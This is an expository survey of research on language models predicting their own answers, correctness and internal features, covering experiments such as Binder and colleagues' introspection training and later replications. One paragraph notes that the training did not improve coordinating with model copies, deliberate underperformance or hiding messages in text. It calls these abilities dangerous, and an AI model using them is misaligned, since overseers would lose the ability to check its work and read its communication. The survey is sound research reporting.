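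### Forecasting whether an answer will be right

Some heads are trained to predict whether the model's answer will be correct before the model has written any of it. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an early one in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They called its output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. To get training data, they had the model answer each question many times and recorded which answers were right. If the model got 20 out of 30 right, the head should output about two-thirds. The head worked well on the kinds of questions it was trained on and partly generalized to others. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer.

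On new kinds of tasks, the head's probabilities still separated easier questions from harder ones to some extent, but they no longer matched the model's success rate. If the head were well calibrated, the model would be right on 70% of the questions to which the head gave a probability of 0.7.

Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, built a newer version for Qwen3-8B. They append a special marker to the end of the prompt and apply a LoRA adapter only at the marker's position. A linear classifier reads the resulting state and outputs the probability of success. If $H$ holds the states at all positions, each adapted part of the network computes

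$$HW + (H\Delta W) \odot M$$

where $W$ holds the original weights, $\Delta W$ is the adapter's addition, and the mask $M$ is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. The software also deletes the marker's stored results before the model starts writing. The answer is therefore exactly what the model would have produced without the head. Adapters that produce verbal reports, like that of Shenoy and colleagues, alter the network throughout the reply and can't offer this.

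Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues labelled the training data by having a second language model judge Qwen3-8B's answers. They compared their method with DeBERTa-v3-large, a separate text classifier trained on the same labels. On two of the three datasets, they also compared it with a plain classifier applied to Qwen3-8B's state at the last token of the prompt. The scores are ROC-AUC, the probability that the head ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 50% for guessing.

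| Prompts | Separate classifier | Plain classifier on the model's state | IntroLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 75.8% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Questions with long reference texts | 71.8% | 81.0% | 86.3% |
| Everyday chat | 86.3% | not compared | 90.1% |

On the two sets of questions, most of the advantage comes simply from reading the model's activations, since the plain classifier already has most of it. The marker and adapter help more with long texts. The model failed on only 14% of the long-text prompts, and Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues also measured how precisely each method picks out those failures. IntroLM scored 46.7% and the separate classifier 26.8%, while guessing would score about 14%.

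The table does not prove that the model has privileged access to its own abilities, because the comparison is uneven. DeBERTa-v3-large has 435 million parameters and Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion, so IntroLM starts out much better at understanding the questions. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues add that classifiers of DeBERTa's family typically accept only 512 tokens, while the long prompts average about 1,500. A fair test would compare IntroLM with a different 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same labels.

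Correctness is also an odd test of self-knowledge, because it depends on facts about the world as well as on what the model would answer. A head can predict correctness well by recognising questions that are hard for most models, without using anything particular to the model it is attached to.

ROC-AUC measures ranking, not calibration. A head that gave every success 0.9 and every failure 0.8 would score 100%, even though the model fails every time the head predicts an 80% chance of success. Ranking is enough for some uses. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues send prompts with low scores to a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and choose the cut-off by testing. At equal reliability, their system called the larger model up to 50% less often than a system using the separate classifier, although they counted the larger model as always right. A doctor who wants to know how likely an answer is to be wrong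 needs a calibrated number, and the P(IK) results suggest that its calibration should be checked again for each new kind of question.

### Training a network to predict its own activations

Drafters and correctness heads can be trained without changing the model they describe. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when learning to forecast can change the network. They trained small classifiers to predict some of their own activations in addition to their main task.

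The idea came from attention schema theory, a neuroscience theory developed by Michael Graziano, a member of the team. It holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of the body, and that this model helps people control their attention and work out what others are attending to. Premakumar and colleagues wanted to know how building a self-model affects the system that builds it.

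They trained each network to minimise a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + w_s L_s, \qquad L_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{a}_i - a_i)^2$$

$L_c$ measures errors on the main task. In $L_s$, the numbers $a_i$ are the activations in a chosen layer and $\hat{a}_i$ are the network's predictions of them. The weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of each task. Training can reduce $L_s$ by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

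To see how the second route works, suppose the output layer predicts a single activation $a$ by multiplying it by a weight $w$. The error is $(wa - a)^2 = (w-1)^2a^2$. With $w = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, it is 1. Moving $w$ closer to 1 reduces the error, but so does making $a$ smaller, and halving $a$ cuts the error to a quarter. At $w = 1$ the output layer would copy the activation, and the pressure to shrink $a$ would disappear. Copying was possible in the experiments because the outputs sat directly above a layer they had to predict, and the trained output layer moved partway towards it. The main task limits the shrinking, since a network that shrank all its activations to zero could no longer tell one image from another.

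The team tried this on three tasks: recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), sorting small colour photographs into ten categories (CIFAR-10), and telling positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDB). The digit networks had one hidden layer of 64 to 512 units. The team used ResNet-18, a standard image network, for the photographs. They trained each version ten times, then removed the extra outputs so that it had the same structure as networks trained only on the main task, and compared the two.

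They measured complexity in two ways. The first was the spread of the weights in the final layer, reasoning that a network with many weights near zero effectively uses fewer of them. The second was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which indicates roughly how many independent directions in weight space affect the result. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the RLCT. For two weights with loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, these settings form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, they form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$.

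Self-prediction lowered both measures on all three tasks, and giving it more importance (a higher $w_s$) usually lowered them further. The paper shows the reductions in graphs but doesn't give a summary number for their size. On the photographs, the RLCT fell steadily as $w_s$ rose, while the spread of the weights stayed below the baseline but didn't fall steadily. The clear exceptions were the digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden units, which failed to learn the digits properly when $w_s$ was 20 or 50 and had meaningless RLCT values. Otherwise, accuracy changed little, with a slight gain on the film reviews.

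Premakumar and colleagues conclude that a network learns to model itself partly by becoming easier to model. This explanation is plausible for the activations, but it doesn't fully account for the measurements. A network that shrinks its activations needs larger final-layer weights to produce the same scores for each category, yet those weights became smaller. The experiment also can't show whether self-prediction has a special effect, because it didn't compare self-prediction with weight decay, a direct penalty on large weights that developers often use to simplify networks, or with predicting something unrelated to the network. The RLCT values are also estimates from a random sampling method, and the team chose its settings partly by inspecting graphs.

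The team hopes this training will help alignment by making AI systems easier for people and other AI systems to predict, and therefore better at cooperating, with little loss in performance. The experiment didn't test this, because no second system tried to predict the networks.

### What later experiments add

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained image classifiers with and without an attention schema, an added module that predicts the network's own attention. A second network then had to tell the first network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones. Its accuracy was 52.8% when neither network had a schema, 54.6% when only the second did, 70.6% when only the first did, and 80.9% when both did. Most of the gain came from giving the first network a schema. The schema did not significantly affect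 how well the networks classified images.

This fits the idea that self-modelling makes a network more predictable, but another explanation is possible. The module that predicts attention also sets some of the attention scores to zero. Scrambling may visibly destroy the pattern of zeros, which would make the real patterns easier to recognise even if self-prediction had no effect. Testing a network that zeroes scores in the same way but isn't trained to predict its own attention would separate the two explanations.

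Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together, with a penalty for colouring the same pixels. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when only one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels while its partner coloured few, which suggests that the partner had become easier to predict.

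There appears to be no independent replication of the original complexity result. Related work has mostly tested whether self-prediction improves performance, with mixed results. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, trained small agents to find food and avoid predators, and added self-monitoring modules, including one that forecast the agent's own internal state five steps ahead. Across 20 training runs per condition, the modules brought no significant benefit, and a version trained on random targets did equally well. Feeding the forecasts and other monitoring signals directly into the agent's decisions seemed to work better than keeping them separate, but not significantly better than no self-monitoring.

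*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) used a related task, in which part of an agent predicts the agent's next internal representation. This task was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) trains networks to predict the effects of altering particular components of themselves. This is closer to what an auditor wants because it covers the components' causal effects as well as their current values.

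Little of this carries over directly to large language models. A digit classifier gives one of ten answers and has a single hidden layer, so it has little to simplify and no long chain of behaviour to forecast. The right value of $w_s$ ranged from about 1 to 500 across three small tasks, and too high a value ruined some of the networks. Nobody knows what value would suit a model with hundreds of billions of weights, or what abilities the model might lose as its activations became simpler. A model with very predictable activations could also still behave badly in a rare situation that its training never covered, and an overseer with a list of predicted activations wouldn't have a description in words of what the model was going to do.

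## Training a model to predict its own answers

Binder and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about what they would do. Their paper first appeared in October 2024 and was published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Rudolf Laine and colleagues had already asked such questions of models without this training. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they found several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, somewhat good at predicting their own outputs. Binder and colleagues added the training and a test of whether the trained model knows anything about itself that another model couldn't learn from the same examples.

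### How the training works

Each training example starts with an object-level prompt, which gives the model a task. In one example, the prompt lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks for the next country. The model answers "Togo" at temperature 0, and software extracts a property of the answer, such as its second character, "o". The researchers then write a hypothetical question that quotes the prompt and asks for the second character of the model's response. They fine-tune the model to answer this question with "o". This training example leaves out the full answer, but a question about the first word of the response would have "Togo" as its answer.

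The other properties include the first, second or third word of the response, whether the response starts with a vowel, and whether a number is even. For multiple-choice questions, the model may have to predict whether it would choose from a named group of options, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. As in the number example, the model must make its prediction without first writing out its answer or any reasoning.

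Binder and colleagues trained each model on about 30,000 samples, using each sample once. The samples came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences to complete, sequences of countries, sequences of colours, school science questions, and dilemmas about wealth and about power. They tested the models on six others: story sentences, sequences of animals, sequences of English words, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and dilemmas about short-term rewards and about survival. The properties were the same in training and testing, so a model might have practised giving the second character of a country's name but never of an animal's.

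### What the training improved

On the held-out datasets, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B went from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5 from 16.3% to 37.3%. The averages combine very different results:

| Property | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
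| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Fits a described ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Within a group of options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Binder and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of always giving the most common answer for that model, dataset and property. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always saying "even" is right 80% of the time and requires no knowledge of the sequence. The paper's charts show this baseline without printing its values. Untrained models scored close to it on average. After training, GPT-4o beat it on some properties but not on others, such as the third word.

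For a question with two possible answers, the baseline, which uses no information about the prompt, is always at least 50%. GPT-4o's 60.7% on the even-or-odd question beats it by at most about 11 points, and GPT-3.5, which scored 45.9% after training, did worse than the baseline. Accuracy on the second character more than doubled, which is better evidence that the models learned something about individual answers.

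Some of the improvement also comes from trained models giving valid answers more often. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions or replied in the wrong form, and Binder and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. Trained models almost always complied, so comparing two of them avoids this problem.

### Cross-prediction

Binder and colleagues define a model M1 as knowing a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails this test because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails too, since it is likely to be in the training data or the prompt.

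Nobody outside the developers has the full training data of a model like GPT-4o, so the experiment compares two models instead. The researchers first train a model, say Llama 70B, to predict itself, and call the result M1. Then, in a step called cross-prediction, they train a second model, say GPT-4o, on the same number and mix of questions about M1, with M1's behaviour as the correct answers. If both models learned only from the examples, M1 should have no consistent advantage in predicting itself on new datasets.

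Llama 70B predicted its own answers more accurately than GPT-4o did (48.5% versus 31.8%), although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers more accurately than Llama did (49.4% versus 36.6%). Greater ability could explain an advantage for one of the two models but not for both. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points, and it disappeared on the datasets used for training.

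Fine-tuning a model to predict itself slightly changes its behaviour. Binder and colleagues therefore trained M2 on M1's behaviour after M1's fine-tuning, which should help M2 if it makes any difference. They also checked whether questions that called the other model "you" confused M2. GPT-4o predicted GPT-4 with 34.9% accuracy when the questions said "you" and 35.7% when they said "another model", compared with 48.6% when GPT-4 predicted itself.

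More data didn't close the gap either. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama was 30.8% after 1,000 examples and 35.2% after 10,000, then stayed level up to 30,000. The final figure, 35.1%, is slightly above the 31.8% in the main comparison, so results evidently vary between runs or test sets. Both figures are more than 13 points below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself.

These results are good evidence that a model can gain more from such training than a different model does. The conclusion that the model has privileged access is more controversial, because M1 and M2 also differ in other ways. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, but does not accept that this shows they are aware of their own processing.

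### Predicting probabilities

If M1 uses information about its own answers, it might also be able to predict how likely each one is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model asked to name an animal outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is "a" in both "cat" and "bat", so a perfectly calibrated self-prediction of the second letter would give "a" a probability of 60% + 10% = 70% and "e" 30%.

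The training data doesn't contain these percentages. The models trained on answers at temperature 0, where this one would always output "cat", so the label would be "a". To test calibration, Binder and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. They sorted the answers into bins by how often they occurred, then measured the gap between the average real probability and the average predicted probability in each bin. A bin with a real probability of 70% and a predicted probability of 60% has a gap of 10 points. The score is the average gap, so lower is better.

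When Llama predicted the second letter of the next animal it would name, its probabilities were off by an average of 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after. GPT-4o trained to predict Llama was off by 21.3 points, only slightly better than the untrained Llama. GPT-4o also predicted its own probabilities better than Llama did on all four properties tested. On ethical stances, GPT-4o was off by 6.9 points and Llama by 42.4.

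The results for Llama were less consistent. On ethical stances, its predictions of itself were off by 25.3 points, slightly worse than before training (24.8) and clearly worse than GPT-4o's predictions of it (19.5). Binder and colleagues point out that the trained models are also well calibrated for their second and third most likely answers, but these answers have smaller probabilities and so leave less room for error. For its most likely second letter alone, GPT-4o was still off by 22.1 points.

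### When the behaviour changes

A model could do well in these tests by storing facts about how it behaved during training. To test for this, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour after teaching it to predict itself. They fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. The new data contained no hypothetical questions. If the model once continued a list of countries with "Somalia" but now continues it with "China", its self-prediction for the second letter should change from "o" to "h".

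They then asked the model to predict its behaviour on new prompts where that behaviour had changed. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time, its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, and neither in the remaining cases.

On a question with two possible answers, every prediction must match either the old behaviour or the new one, so guessing would match each 50% of the time. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new ethical stance 76.0% of the time and its old one 24.0%. For groups of multiple-choice options, the figures were 66.4% and 33.6%. The model had clearly updated its predictions on these questions, though many still matched its old behaviour.

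GPT-4 gave similar results. On average, Llama's predictions also matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (30.4% against 19.5%), but on the question about groups of options they matched its old behaviour 69.6% of the time. The paper calls the results for GPT-3.5 weaker, but its chart for that model repeats numbers from the earlier comparison of accuracy before and after training, so it's impossible to tell how much weaker they are.

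Fine-tuning might also have made GPT-4o's behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict, which Premakumar and colleagues' classifiers make plausible. Binder and colleagues removed some test prompts so that always giving the most common answer would work equally well for the old and new behaviour. The result hardly changed, at 36.3% for the new behaviour and 21.3% for the old.

The researchers kept the second round of fine-tuning small because models trained on more than 1,000 samples began to lose their ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction questions would reduce this decline. A developer who relied on this ability would have to check it again after every update to the model.

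### Self-simulation as a guess at the mechanism

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Suppose the prompt is the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and the model is asked for the second character of its response. The earlier layers might produce something equivalent to "Fuji", and the later ones might then extract the "u". They think the calibration results suggest that a model may simulate the whole distribution of its possible answers as well as the most likely one.

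They present this as speculation, and they didn't look inside the networks. Self-simulation is consistent with the drop in accuracy for later parts of a response. Llama correctly predicted the first word of its response 67.3% of the time, the second 12.2% and the third 6.1%. Simulating a later word would take more forward passes than the model has when it predicts its own answer. The drop isn't strong evidence for self-simulation, though, because later words are harder for any predictor to guess from the prompt.

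Extracting the property may also be difficult in itself. Llama scored 63.7% on the first character of its response, lower than on the first word, and GPT-4o scored 58.4% on the character and 61.6% on the word. A model that predicts the first word correctly should also get its first character right. Unless a different mix of prompts explains the difference, the models sometimes predict the right word but fail to identify its first letter.

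### What the training did not achieve

For properties that depend on a long response, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They couldn't predict the name of the main character in a 500-word detective story, whether their review of a film would be positive, or how long a response would be. Self-simulation would explain these failures too.

Some of these tests are less informative than others. One question about length is how many words the model would use to explain photosynthesis in a short paragraph, with the options "1 to 10", "11 to 20" and "more than 20". Almost any paragraph has more than 20 words, so it is hard to do much better than always choosing that option.

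In the first version of their paper, Binder and colleagues report that the models had no advantage at predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. The task was to predict whether a model would change its answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama 70B learned to predict this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, compared with a 50% baseline, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 76.5%. Whether a model changes its answer may depend mostly on things an outside observer can see, such as how hard the question is.

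The training also did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. Laine and colleagues' Situational Awareness Dataset tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. GPT-4o scored 0.47 before training and 0.48 afterwards. A version trained on similar tasks, but with worked examples in the prompt so that it didn't need to introspect, scored 0.49. The one clear gain, from 0.26 to 0.41, was in predicting tokens, which is almost the same as the training task. Binder and colleagues also found no clear improvement in predicting whether an answer would be correct, coordinating with copies of itself, deliberately underperforming, or hiding messages in text. The lack of improvement in the last three is reassuring because those abilities could be dangerous.

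Binder and colleagues concede that the tasks on which the models succeeded have no direct practical use. For example, anyone can find the second letter of a model's answer by running the prompt. The training would become useful if it also enabled models to predict behaviour that is expensive or dangerous to observe.

### Newer models

Later work has reproduced the basic training effect. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) repeated the training with 30,000 examples on four newer models and tested them on kinds of behaviour left out of the training. Its questions differ from the original ones, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-4o.

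| Model | Most common answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% |

After training, all four models scored 26 to 33 points above what they would get by always guessing the most common answer. Two were already well above that baseline before training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by almost 24 points, so some newer models can predict their own answers fairly well without special training. The replication doesn't include cross-prediction, so it confirms that models can learn the task but not that they predict themselves better than other models can.

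Blandfort and Pawar then asked the same trained models about their general tendencies, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in different academic subjects when a user pressured them. Learning to predict their answers to single prompts had done little to help the models predict these tendencies. After training, the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship, rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen, and stayed close to zero for the other two models.

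Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation. When a model reads a prompt, its activations come to contain information about its next answer, and training only has to connect that information to the report. A rate across many situations isn't present in any single forward pass, so training can only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number, which wouldn't help with new types. They call this an interpretation and suggest testing it by looking for the rates in a model's activations.

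Training directly on rates works, within limits. In another experiment, models saw a few sample questions and were asked how many out of 100 similar ones they would answer with "yes". The aim was to capture each model's bias towards saying "yes" regardless of content. For new categories of question, training raised the correlation between predicted and actual bias from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama and from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma. It also changed the bias itself, by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Gemma, so records collected before training can be out of date by the end of it. One could measure the new behaviour and train again, but this cycle might not settle, as when correcting a forecast that affects its own outcome.

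Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, widened the range of questions to nine types. A model might have to predict its full output, its chance of answering correctly, or how often a certain feature will appear in its responses. One question asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a programming task was to use any of a list of built-in functions. It estimated 92%, but only one of its five solutions did, a rate of 20%. The scoring rule gives

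$$1 - (0.92 - 0.20)^2 \approx 0.48$$

A score like this means little without a baseline, so Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the model's overall tendencies. If a change to the prompt alters a model's answer in 5% of cases, a predictor that always predicts no change is right 95% of the time, so a model that also scores 95% has a skill of zero.

They trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they let models write a short explanation before each prediction. Average prediction skill rose in three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to types of question left out of training. They took most of the training labels from the model as it was before training, assuming that its behaviour would change little. That assumption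 is worth checking, because Llama's bias changed in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment.

In two other experiments, this kind of training generalised further. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and both improved on a separate test with hints planted in the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models to have random preferences and then trained them on accurate reports of those preferences. The models also got better at reporting preferences they already had, in areas that none of the fine-tuning covered. The correlation between reported and actual preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other.

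A model may get better at predicting its own answers without privileged access. Zeng and colleagues tested how well their training transferred between models and concluded that the improvement may come from cues in the prompt or from general knowledge of how language models behave.

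## Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

In Binder and colleagues' cross-prediction experiment, Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted its own answers better than the other model did, although both had trained on the same facts. Each model may have information about itself that the other can't get. But a model also resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and that alone might explain the result.

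### The similarity objection

One critic made this point with an analogy from statistics. Suppose we randomly split a dataset in half and fit both a linear and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear models will probably agree with each other more than either agrees with a logistic model, but we wouldn't conclude from this that linear regression introspects.

The analogy fits because a question about a model's answer contains the original task. Fine-tuning may simply teach the model to ignore the words "if you were asked" and work out the second letter of the next country in the list. The model would then predict itself well because it does the same task twice, using ordinary two-step reasoning of the kind needed to name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton".

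Binder and colleagues replied that the result was not guaranteed, because before any training, Llama 70B predicted GPT-3.5's answers better than GPT-3.5 did. They also argued that a model can learn something true about itself even if it only repeats the task internally. People do this when they imagine the trolley problem, where pulling a lever would kill one person and save five, and learn about their values from the choice they imagine making. This only works if the answer is specific to the model. Predicting that a model would advise a company to charge subscription fees might reveal something about it, but predicting that it would name Paris as the capital of France reveals nothing.

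The two sides mostly agree about what the network may be doing but disagree about whether to call it introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that self-simulation can involve privileged access, but argues that introspection also requires internal states that represent other internal states. It compares this to the difference between a program that uses the values in its memory and one that can also obtain descriptions of those values. Someone who only wants accurate forecasts can ignore this distinction. The similarity objection matters more to them, because it implies that a second model very similar to the first should predict the first almost as well as the first predicts itself.

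### A test with near-identical models

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. None of the models had been specially trained to predict their own behaviour.

The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, they measured how much more likely a model was to produce the first sentence, $S_1$, than the second, $S_2$:

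$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, with "1" and "2" as the possible answers, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. They called this $\Delta\text{Meta}$. If model $A$ has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of another model $B$, even when $B$ is almost identical:

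$$\text{corr}(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_A) > \text{corr}(\Delta\text{Meta}_A, \Delta\text{Direct}_B)$$

A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but being the same model gave no advantage beyond similarity. When Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, models matched their own probabilities slightly less well than the pattern across other pairs of models would suggest.

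In a second experiment, the models chose between two possible next words. The test had 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings have no right answer, so models couldn't agree simply by all being right. The result was the same, even when the researchers looked only at the largest models.

This is the most careful control for similarity in the debate, but the test had little chance of finding an advantage. On grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, so the answers were a poor guide to any model's probabilities. The closely matched models all came from one family. The questions were also about English, not about what the model itself would write. Linguists treat people's judgements of this kind as introspective evidence, but a language model could answer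 using text about grammar from its training data.

These results don't contradict Binder and colleagues' findings either, because their models also predicted themselves poorly before training. Repeating cross-prediction with a nearly identical model as the outsider would be more informative. If that model learned to predict the first model as well as the first model predicts itself, similarity would explain the whole advantage of self-prediction.

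### The temperature dispute

Researchers also disagree about whether a model has to know itself better than an outsider does to count as introspective, and if so, by how much. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report.

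Comșa and Shanahan first asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They concluded that the model was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

Their positive example is the sampling temperature, the number $\tau$ that makes a model's choice of tokens more or less random. Users can set it for each conversation, so a model can't have learned the current value in training. The network doesn't receive the number as input either, because the software applies it to the scores the network has already produced. But the temperature affects which tokens appear, and the model can read those tokens. If Gemini correctly infers a low temperature from its own predictable prose, the temperature has caused the report, which satisfies the lightweight definition.

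Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it. Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which an AI introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using the same amount of computation or less.

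They then tested four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and judged whether its temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence, some for a "crazy" one, and some for neither. Every model almost always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature.

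In a second study, the models judged whether sentences that they or other models had written came from a clearly low or high temperature. A model judging its own temperature right after writing a sentence was no more accurate than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

Barez and colleagues list this among the negative results on privileged access. It is good evidence against the temperature example but weak evidence about self-knowledge in general, because none of the models did better than chance, and comparing an insider with an outsider can't reveal much when neither can do the task. In principle, a model could have an advantage here because it can compute how improbable each token of its sentence was under its own probabilities, which another model can only estimate. Many improbable tokens would suggest a high temperature, but the models evidently didn't use this information.

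The compute-based definition is useful because it explains why anyone would want a model to introspect instead of studying it from outside, which is to learn something with less computation or more reliably. But the definition causes a problem when the answer is a single token. Anyone who can run the model can get that token with one forward pass, and a self-prediction also takes one pass and may be wrong. Taken literally, the definition would then exclude much of what Binder and colleagues' models learned, even though Song and colleagues cite that work as evidence of privileged access. Predicting the outcome of a thousand tokens of reasoning in a single pass would be a much better candidate for introspection, because an outsider would have to generate all thousand tokens.

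### Knowing whether an answer will be right

IntroLM predicts Qwen3-8B's success from the model's own activations, but its developers compared it only with a much smaller outside classifier. Other researchers have compared models with outsiders of similar size.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of them would answer exam questions correctly. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both its own and Llama's, probably because it knows more about the subjects. When they saw only the questions, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's success, and likewise Llama's. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models learn to predict correctness mainly from records of which questions models get right.

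Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons could hide a real advantage. They trained simple classifiers to predict one model's success from its own activations or from those of another model reading the same question. Overall, the other model's activations usually worked just as well. But the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Activations that predict the other model's own success therefore also predict the first model's success well.

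The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions for all three models on all three datasets. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones. Mathematics questions still showed no advantage. This makes sense if factual success depends on which facts a particular model has learned, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be detected from any model's activations.

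The advantage on factual questions is real but very small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier and a perfect score. In a follow-up that added a larger outside model, Gemma 2 9B's advantage on one trivia dataset was 3.4 percentage points, or 6.8% of the gap. This implies that the outside classifier scored about 50%, no better than guessing, and that using Gemma's own activations raised the score to only about 53%. The choice of questions also puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because anything its activations reveal about its own success is now misleading. Since the classifiers read activations directly, the experiment doesn't test whether a model can put this information into words.

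### Explaining internal features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what happens inside a network. The main task was to describe features, which are directions in a model's activations that tend to correspond to recognisable patterns in text. If a feature is strongly active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names".

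The researchers fine-tuned several explainer models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, using existing descriptions of those features as training targets. They fed each feature to the explainer as if it were a token. Explainers whose activations differ in width from Llama 3.1 8B's also had to learn a conversion between the two widths. The researchers then tested the explainers on new features, on whole activations, and on the differences between activations for pairs of similar sentences.

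They scored each description by having another model use it to predict how active the feature would be on each token of a text, then correlating the predictions with the real values. The table shows these correlations multiplied by 100.

| Model explaining Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
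| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
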